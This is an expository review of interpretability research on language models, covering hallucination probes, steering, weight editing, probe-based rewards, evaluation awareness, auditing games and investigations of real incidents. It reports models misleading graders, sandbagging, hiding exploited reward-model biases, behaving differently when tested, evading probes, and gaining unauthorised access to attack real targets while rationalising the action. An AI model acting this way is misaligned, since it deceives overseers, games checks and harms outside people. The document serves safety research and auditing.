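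Most of the predictive information was in the catalogue numbers, which alone gave a score of 0.983 for Qwen2.5-7B. On multiple-choice questions, where there was more room to improve, adding activations raised the score for Llama from 0.769 to 0.808. Li and colleagues conclude that a probe's score alone does not establish how much the probe adds.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a similar result. Activations predicted whether an answer was right with accuracy at most about 3 percentage points above the best baseline built from the prompt and the question's category, and they did worse on obscure questions. The paper's plausible explanation is that activations must encode whether the model will refuse, because its own computation determines that, but they need not encode whether an answer is right, because that depends on the world.

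### What detectors learn instead of error

As noted in the previous section, a probe may be detecting only how hard a question is. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured how much this matters. They sampled ten answers to each question and computed AUROC first over all answers together, as is usual, and then only between right and wrong answers to the same question. A detector that measures only difficulty gives all ten answers the same score, so it gets 0.5 on the second measure.

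The LOTUS detector compresses the activations of nine middle layers into 896 numbers and passes them to a standard classifier. In the paper that introduced it, LOTUS scored between 0.79 and 0.92 on the usual measure across two models and four datasets. It beat an earlier detector, HARP, and six methods that need no labels in all eight cases, and another trained detector, ACT-ViT, in six. Question difficulty explains part of these scores, but both LOTUS and HARP can also distinguish between answers to the same question. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, comparing only answers to the same question lowered LOTUS's score from 0.88 to 0.82 and HARP's from 0.78 to 0.68.

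How researchers split their data can also inflate results. If they randomly split the answers rather than the questions, nearly every question appears in both the training and the test set. When Sharma and colleagues did this, HARP's score for Qwen on one dataset rose from 0.68 to 0.81 with no change to the detector.

The problem is worse on RAGTruth, a dataset for checking whether answers are faithful to material supplied in the prompt. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that one of its three tasks, turning structured data into text, had a much higher error rate than the others. For Llama-2-7B, the rate was 86%, compared with 52% for answering questions and 46% for summaries. They wrote a rule that labels every answer to that task wrong and every other answer right, and it scored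 0.71. The leading detector, ReDeEP, scored 0.73 to 0.75 over the three tasks together, but one version scored only 0.40 to 0.64 on individual tasks.

### New topics and new models

Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. All the detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. Obeso and colleagues' probes did far better on unfamiliar medical and mathematical text. This may be because the probes had larger and more varied training data, or because contradicting a supplied document is a different kind of error from misremembering a fact. A good score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

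How well a detector transfers between models depends on what it takes as input. On TruthfulQA, LOTUS trained on Qwen's activations scored only 0.64 when applied to Llama's, because the two models represent things in different coordinates. A linear map between the two coordinate systems, learned from unlabelled answers, raised the score to 0.87, close to the 0.89 of a detector trained directly on Llama.

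Obeso and colleagues instead gave one model's text to a second model and applied the second model's probe. The scores were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model checking its own text. This suggests that the probes mostly detect whether the text looks false, and depend little on any internal signal of uncertainty in the model that wrote it. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) also probes a different model's activations to find false passages. This approach may work less well for the strongest models, since all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because smaller models lack the knowledge to check it.

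### Errors the model does not register

Suppose a model associates Australia with Sydney so strongly that it always names Sydney as the capital. The token probability is high, and ten sampled answers all agree, so the semantic entropy is 0. A probe would help only if the model's activations differed between recalling a false association and recalling a fact.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model's internal signals mostly do not show whether its answer is wrong. The study separated errors with no basis in what the model has learned from errors that follow a misleading association. Activations for the second kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detectors missed them. The activations seemed to show whether the model was recalling something, but not whether what it recalled was true. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied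 the strength of such associations. It reports that the resulting errors are confident and consistent, persist in larger models, and are missed by detectors based on confidence, agreement or probes.

The robustness margins show the same problem. Llama's wrong answers on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, had a higher average margin (0.137) than its right answers on SciQ (0.112) or PopQA (0.127). Liang and colleagues found activations most helpful on confident errors, so some of these errors can be detected internally. But a model that has learned a popular misconception may have no internal sign of the error, in which case only an outside source can reveal it.

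### From a score to an alarm

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false, and a detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (30%) are right. If 30% of the claims were false instead of 5%, the same detector would raise 310 alarms, and 240 of them (77%) would be right. AUROC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common errors are. For half the alarms to be right when 5% of claims are false, the detector would have to flag only about 4% of true claims while still catching 80% of false ones.

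Whether 30% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Deleting every flagged claim would remove 95 true claims along with 40 false ones. Checking the flagged claims with a web search or a human reviewer makes more sense, because it would find 40 of the 50 errors while checking only 135 claims instead of 1,000. The ten missed errors would probably include many of the model's confident mistakes.

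## Does knowing the mechanism help to improve a model?

Knowing the mechanism has helped to improve models in some cases, but a simpler method often works as well or better. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers on finding the component behind a behaviour and intervening on it to improve the model. Researchers can intervene while the model runs, edit its weights, or change its training process or training data. Some of these interventions require much more knowledge of the mechanism than others.

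### Steering a model while it runs

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream as the model writes:

new h = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction that represents the wanted property, and α sets the strength. Researchers usually find v by averaging the activations on texts that show the property and subtracting the average on texts that don't. They also take v from the weights of a probe or the direction of an SAE feature, or train v to make the wanted responses more likely.

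A difference of averages includes everything that differs between the two sets of texts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by drawing about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. The resulting direction pointed mostly towards the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85), and its steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31 out of 2. The paper's method keeps only the parts of the difference along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. It scored 0.54 on the same examples.

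Setting α too high makes the text incoherent. When *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at a strength of 3, only 20% of 313 responses passed a coherence test, and at a strength of 5 only 1% did. Accuracy tends to fall with coherence. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the least coherent responses of steered Llama models were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent. Even at a moderate strength, the same vector can work well on one prompt, do nothing on another and have the opposite effect on a third, according to earlier work summarised in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

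### Steering against prompting

The obvious alternative is to ask the model for what one wants. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two for sets of 500 concepts in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its response. A language model then gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was

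score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A response with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. For each steering method and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half the instructions and tested it on the other half. They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in text.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
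|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly performed best. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A probe only needs a direction that separates two kinds of text, and pushing the model along that direction doesn't necessarily make it write either kind.

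SAEs did poorly partly because the wrong features were chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features are closely tied either to particular inputs or to particular outputs, and few to both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that people had given Stack Exchange posts. For several subjects, the best-matched features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though as a group they still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered the features by their effect on the output, but leaving this step out made little difference. Knowing more about a feature helped in both studies, but they differ on whether researchers have to measure its effect on the output or can rely on the texts that activate it.

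Several later methods have edged past prompting on parts of AxBench. One that set a new record on two of its subsets came from studying what a prompt does inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same response with and without the steering instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction had a large effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

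new h = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

They trained w, b and v in every layer to imitate the effect of the prompt. On two AxBench subsets, this scored 0.871 in the smaller model, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 in the larger one, against 1.075. In the larger model, a constant vector trained the same way in every layer scored 1.053, so most of the gain there came from imitating the prompt throughout the model, and little from varying the strength. In the smaller model, though, the steered answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

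The method has to learn from a prompt that already works, so it can't replace prompting entirely. On a separate test of formatting instructions, prompting beat every activation method in two of four models. Combining prompting with an activation method was more accurate than prompting alone in all four, but it made the text less coherent in some.

Xenos and colleagues found that whether prompting or steering works better depends on the task. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored 0.97 on AxBench and their steering method scored 0.78. Steering scored higher on questions that invite common misconceptions (80 out of 100, against 59 for prompting) and on personality traits (83 against 75). The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the researchers tuned its settings for each concept but used a short, fixed kind of instruction as the prompt. Someone who can write the prompt should probably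 start with prompting and consider steering if that isn't enough.

The choice of which activations to steer also affects accuracy. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) steered selected activations in Gemma-2-9B and reached an average accuracy of 84.0% on reasoning and mathematics questions, compared with 79.1% when it steered randomly chosen activations.

### Editing facts in the weights

Steering lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the vector. To change a fact permanently, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (rank-one model editing) in 2022. They first used the noise-based form of activation patching, which they called causal tracing, to find where GPT models recall facts. MLP effects were strongest in the middle layers at the subject's last token, close to where Geva and colleagues later found facts about a subject accumulating.

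ROME treats the output matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory. The neuron activations at the subject's last token are the key k*, and the layer's output is the value stored under it. To make "The Space Needle is in" lead to "Paris", the method finds a value v* that produces the new answer, and then changes the matrix:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C summarises how the keys for other text are distributed. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. If C were the identity matrix, the edit would change each key's value in proportion to the key's overlap with k*, so keys at right angles to k* would keep their old values. This is why one edit can carry over to other wordings about the Space Needle while leaving most other facts unchanged.

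ROME used causal tracing to look for where a model stores facts, and then used the results to choose where to edit them. If tracing does find where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where it shows the largest effect for that fact. In 2023 Hase and colleagues tested this and found almost no such relationship. Which layer they edited predicted success far better than the tracing result did, and they could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little. When they altered the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, a relationship appeared for one version of the task, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

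Causal tracing still shows which states carry the information when the model recalls a fact. But an edit only has to write a strong enough signal into the residual stream somewhere before the answer, and many layers can do that, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. ROME's formula came from the general idea that MLP layers work like a memory, and the detailed map of each fact seems to have added little.

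### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Fine-tuning data can teach bad habits along with useful skills. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, partly to prevent this. Researchers compute a persona vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), they prompt a model to answer questions with and without the trait, have another model filter the answers, and subtract the average activations without the trait from the average with it.

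Subtracting a trait's vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. In preventative steering, researchers instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose a model has 1 unit of a trait and the training data would push it to 3. If researchers add 2 units during fine-tuning, the model fits the data without changing its weights to increase the trait, and it returns to 1 when they remove the vector.

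Chen and Arditi recommended the method because it preserved scores on MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also preserves the model's refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that showed sycophancy or made-up facts, with and without preventative steering. Without it, the models scored between 89% and 100% for the trait on their scale. The table gives the results at the greatest steering strength they tried. The last two columns show the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that succeeded.

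| Trait and model | Trait left with steering | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Made-up facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Made-up facts, Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Made-up facts, Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |

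Steering against made-up facts barely reduced them in Llama, but it made the model much more likely to refuse harmful requests. Much of this unintended effect probably came from repairing damage done by the training data, which seems to have weakened refusals by itself. Steering against sycophancy changed refusals less, and not always for the better. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Changing the steering strength shifted accuracy on MMLU by no more than 2.1 percentage points, so testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed these side effects. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

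*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) points out that inoculation prompting, a simpler method, also pushes the model towards the bad behaviour during training, but with an instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented three narrow sets of bad examples from making a model broadly harmful, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples. Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations, so preventative steering has to work better than it to be worth using.

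### Using probes as rewards

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Checking a long factual answer means looking up every claim, which is slow and expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, a study from Goodfire, did the checking in advance. A larger model with web search labelled claims and corrections written by Gemma-3-12B, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. Training then went as follows:

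1. One probe finds the checkable claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model has to decide, in a separate context, whether to keep, withdraw or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the withdrawal or correction, and a probe on the copy's activations scores it. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance.
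4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more careful, which accounted for 35 percentage points of the reduction. Another 13 points came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. The untrained model, with the same detectors and inserted corrections, already made about 30% fewer false claims, so much of the probes' benefit came from using them as detectors at run time, and training added to it.

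The side effects seem small. MMLU accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as it did before training (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not just learned to say less. Repeated corrections occasionally made the text break down.

The researchers estimate that using the larger model with web search as the reward for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, against about $3,800 for the probes. A simpler option is to ask Gemma to rate its own corrections. But when the researchers chose among 256 corrections by the untrained model, choosing by the probes' scores succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's ratings. The activations evidently contained useful information that the ratings did not, and the researchers could use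 it without explaining how the model computes it.

### Does this teach the model to evade the probe?

The main objection to such training is that it may break the detector without changing the behaviour. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and a probe reads only the first, while the model's behaviour depends on their sum. Training that penalises the probe's reading could change the activation from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The model would still misbehave because the sum is the same, but the probe's reading would fall from 3 to 0, so it would no longer detect the misbehaviour.

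In 2024 Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers can find inputs that make a model give harmful answers while a probe classifies its activations as harmless. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simple versions of training against a probe fail in the way critics expect. It adds that blocking the part of a training update that corresponds to an unwanted concept also fails eventually, because the model learns to represent the concept in another way.

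Using a frozen copy rules out the easiest way of evading the probes, which is for the model in training to rearrange its own activations. The copy's weights never change, so the model can raise its reward only through the text it writes, either by writing better corrections or by finding wording that the probe scores too highly. Prasad and colleagues found evidence that the corrections had improved. Checks by the larger model with web search confirmed that false claims had become rarer, and the reward probes picked out good corrections equally well when they ran on the trained model's own activations.

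This is encouraging, but it covers one behaviour and 360 training steps, and the company that develops the method ran the tests. The larger model that judged the results had also supplied the labels for the probes, so any consistent error in its judgement could affect both the probes and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might still lead to evasion. Goodfire also proposes training with one set of interpretability methods and reserving a different set for testing. That would help only if the two sets fail in different ways. Two probes trained on the same labels, for example, might well miss the same thing.

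Training against a probe is also safer when people can check the result without looking inside the model. For example, a web search can show whether a model has started to evade a probe for false claims. Training against a probe for deceptive intentions would be much riskier, because there may be no outside way to tell that the probe has stopped working.

### Training what the model would say if asked

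*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposed counterfactual reflection training, a method that uses no probe, and tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5. The method builds on the paper's finding that Claude models reason partly with internal representations of words they might say, so changing what a model would say about a situation might change how it reasons in that situation, even if nobody asks about it.

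The researchers took 10,000 tasks from reinforcement learning environments, had the model start each one, and stopped it at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection on its situation using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to write the reflection without being shown the principles. They did not train it on any examples of the behaviour they wanted.

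The researchers tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug, secretly created one, and now had to report on its progress. In 100 role-plays, the system prompt gave the model a job with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. A score of 1 means full deception, and 0 means openly admitting or disclosing it. They also removed the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

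| Test and model | Normal | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Created bug, original model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Created bug, trained model | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role-play, original model | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Role-play, trained model | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the vectors undid nearly all the improvement and had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the training worked in the way the researchers predicted. The result of the second test is less clear, because removing the vectors made the original model more deceptive too. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the benefit on that test must come from something else.

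The theory suggested the method, but using it requires only text and the ability to fine-tune a model. Comparing the trained model with the original doesn't show whether ordinary training on honest answers would have worked equally well. Both tests measure honesty, so they wouldn't detect side effects such as unnecessary refusals or worse performance on the tasks.

### Finding a fault in the training data

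Internal evidence can also help developers find out what to fix. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the model's activations in words. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. They referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

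They found the same pattern in five transcripts with five different languages. The descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This made the researchers suspect that the model had learned to look for a hidden native language. Training would teach this if someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

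The discovery supports the explanation, though the direct test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. A simpler method might also have found the fault. Since the symptom was a foreign-language answer to an English prompt, a program that identifies languages could have searched the data for the same mismatch. The NLA gave the researchers a specific reason to look for it, which would be more useful for a fault whose symptom points less clearly to the cause.

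## Can internal evidence show that a model is trustworthy?

Internal evidence can help to show that a model has a particular fault, but it cannot yet show that a model has no serious ones. People who call a model trustworthy may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Internal evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This answer is reliable | A signal that separates right from wrong answers on similar questions, with a known rate of misses |
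| This fault is present | An internal sign of the fault, plus confirmation by a second method |
| This fault is absent | A detector with a known rate of misses, and tests that cover the situations in which the fault could appear |
| This model is safe to deploy | Evidence that each serious fault is absent, or that people would catch its effects in time |

Probes can support claims about single answers, within the limits already described. One well-confirmed example is enough to show that a model has a fault. Claims that a model lacks a fault or is safe are much harder to support because they also cover situations nobody has tested.

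### Does the model know it is being tested?

Developers judge a model's safety largely by putting it in invented situations and watching what it does. These tests are informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at detecting when it was being tested.

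Anthropic used steering to find out how much recognising tests affected Sonnet 4.5's results. According to the system card published with the model, the company suppressed internal representations of a scenario being fake or suspicious, then repeated the tests. Some kinds of bad behaviour became more common, though mostly not more common than in earlier models. So part of the model's good record seemed to depend on recognising tests.

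*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar experiment with the J-lens. In some safety tests the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations brought out malicious tendencies the model had not shown before. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

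Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness made a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaves well only when tested. The best support it cites is an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when tested and then used steering to bring out its ordinary behaviour.

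An increase in bad behaviour after steering is also ambiguous. The representation that a scenario looks fake may overlap with the representation that a request looks suspicious. If so, suppressing the first would also weaken the second, which is a safeguard outside tests too, and the model would probably comply with more harmful requests.

### Measuring suspicion that the model does not write down

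Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the published example, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and never suggested in its written reasoning that the situation was a test. But one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

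For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description of the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test, and the researchers flagged the transcript if at least one did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

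Because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, false alarms add up even with an agreement rate of 97%. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, independently of one another, it would flag 78% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The false alarm rate on ordinary work must therefore be much lower than 3% per description.

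The share of flagged transcripts was above 5% for 10 of the 16 sets of tests. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Written suspicion exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test, and there the NLA's descriptions showed less suspicion than the text did. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. This suggests that a lack of suspicion in an NLA's descriptions is weak evidence that the model did not suspect a test.

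Since nobody can observe what the model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure in all six sets of tests they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven sets, though several differences were small enough to be noise. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

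Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested would be simpler, but the question might prompt it to notice clues it had missed at the time, and a deceptive model could lie. NLAs are less prone to both problems. A linear probe might be too, and would take far less compute.

A model can also think about how its work will be graded. In the audit of Mythos Preview, the model had to write a program without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used a macro anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had not. According to the NLA descriptions, the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead the grader, but it wrote none of this down. Anyone could have found that the line was false by checking the program. The internal evidence added a likely motive, which helps to distinguish deception from carelessness.

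IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

### Finding faults that someone has planted

Auditing games, in which one team has to find a fault that another has trained into a model, show how often audits succeed. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. The training data alone might have been enough, so the result doesn't show that the other teams succeeded because of interpretability.

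Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two in a later version of the game, in which an AI agent audited a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The variant's training included invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The variant learned to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. The auditor won if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

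An auditor with an NLA could win without seeing any training data, which auditors with earlier tools had not reliably done. The NLA also raised the success rate of auditors who could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the game. When the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, an ordinary text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs mainly helped auditors see what the model's odd habits had in common, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

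These results are among the best evidence that reading activations can help an audit. However, the researchers trained the NLA on the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read, and output from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the underlying cause.

Results from other games are less favourable. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and read its answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a game on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test. The institute evaluated ten detection methods, but the auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

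Anthropic has also tested its own audits, which rely mostly on behaviour. Anthropic gives these results:

| Models with planted faults | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| Ten versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instructions to show odd behaviour | Found the behaviour in 7 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, trained to be subtly misaligned | Rated all 4 worse than the comparison models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic but not to hide it | Identified all 3, and wrongly accused neither of 2 sound models |
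| One model that damaged code only after several sessions with the same memory file | Missed it |

The model that the audit missed had a fault designed to evade auditing. The audit never created the conditions that triggered the fault, so looking at activations during the same sessions might not have helped. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and its training monitors flagged the data that had produced that behaviour.

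### What internal evidence added to the incident investigations

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) investigates four real incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and left the internet accessible.

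The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

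Most of the evidence for this conclusion came from behaviour. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read only about 1% of the evidence that way. The investigators also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. At one point in the incident, these signs increased how often the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model carried on about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when the transcript included an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet.

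The investigators used internal evidence to ask whether the model had doubts that it did not write down. They had three results:

- They used a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a matched control.
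- The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its steps. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that it was real.
- In answers to follow-up questions, the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated 2,430 times. In 103 of these answers (4%), the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising.

Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, which seems right. In the follow-up answers, the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the text. The 19% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA describes a simulated environment as real, especially since NLAs often invent details.

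The investigators made a comparison of this kind for another of the four incidents, which involved an unreleased research model. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack a real target but went on with its task. Ten of these answers (5%) showed stable signs of rationalisation, while answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped showed none. This difference is stronger evidence if the model stopped in many answers. If it stopped in only 15, for example, there would be no signs about half the time even if the true rate were also 5%.

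The internal evidence therefore agreed with the behavioural evidence, but the finding of biased reasoning would stand on the behavioural evidence alone. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than internal evidence, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But text may not be enough. In the same investigation, one set of monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they would have concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misconduct this severe either.

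A separate incident took place at AISI in July 2026. AISI had run one security exercise 122 times with several models, and a model took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It took them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the model's motives by recreating the exercise in simulation and asking the model questions. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the targets can't fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other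 companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

Newer Claude models behaved better in tests based on the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is because of better training or because the models recognise the tests. Internal evidence could be much more useful here than it was for reconstructing what Mythos 5 believed. If suppressing the models' evaluation awareness brought the attacks back, that would favour the explanation that they recognise the tests.

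### What an absence of alarms shows

Suppose a detector watches a model in 300 independent trials and raises no alarm. If the fault occurs in a share p of situations and the detector never misses it, the probability of this result is

probability of no alarms = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

At p = 1%, this is about 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault occurs in no more than about 1% of situations. If the detector catches only a share s of faults, the probability becomes (1 − sp)³⁰⁰, and the bound gets weaker:

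| Share of faults the detector catches | Highest fault rate consistent with no alarms (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 0% | No limit |

Even the best of these bounds is weak for a widely used model. A fault rate of 1% over a million tasks means 10,000 faults. To lower the bound to one in a million, a perfect detector would have to find no faults in about three million trials.

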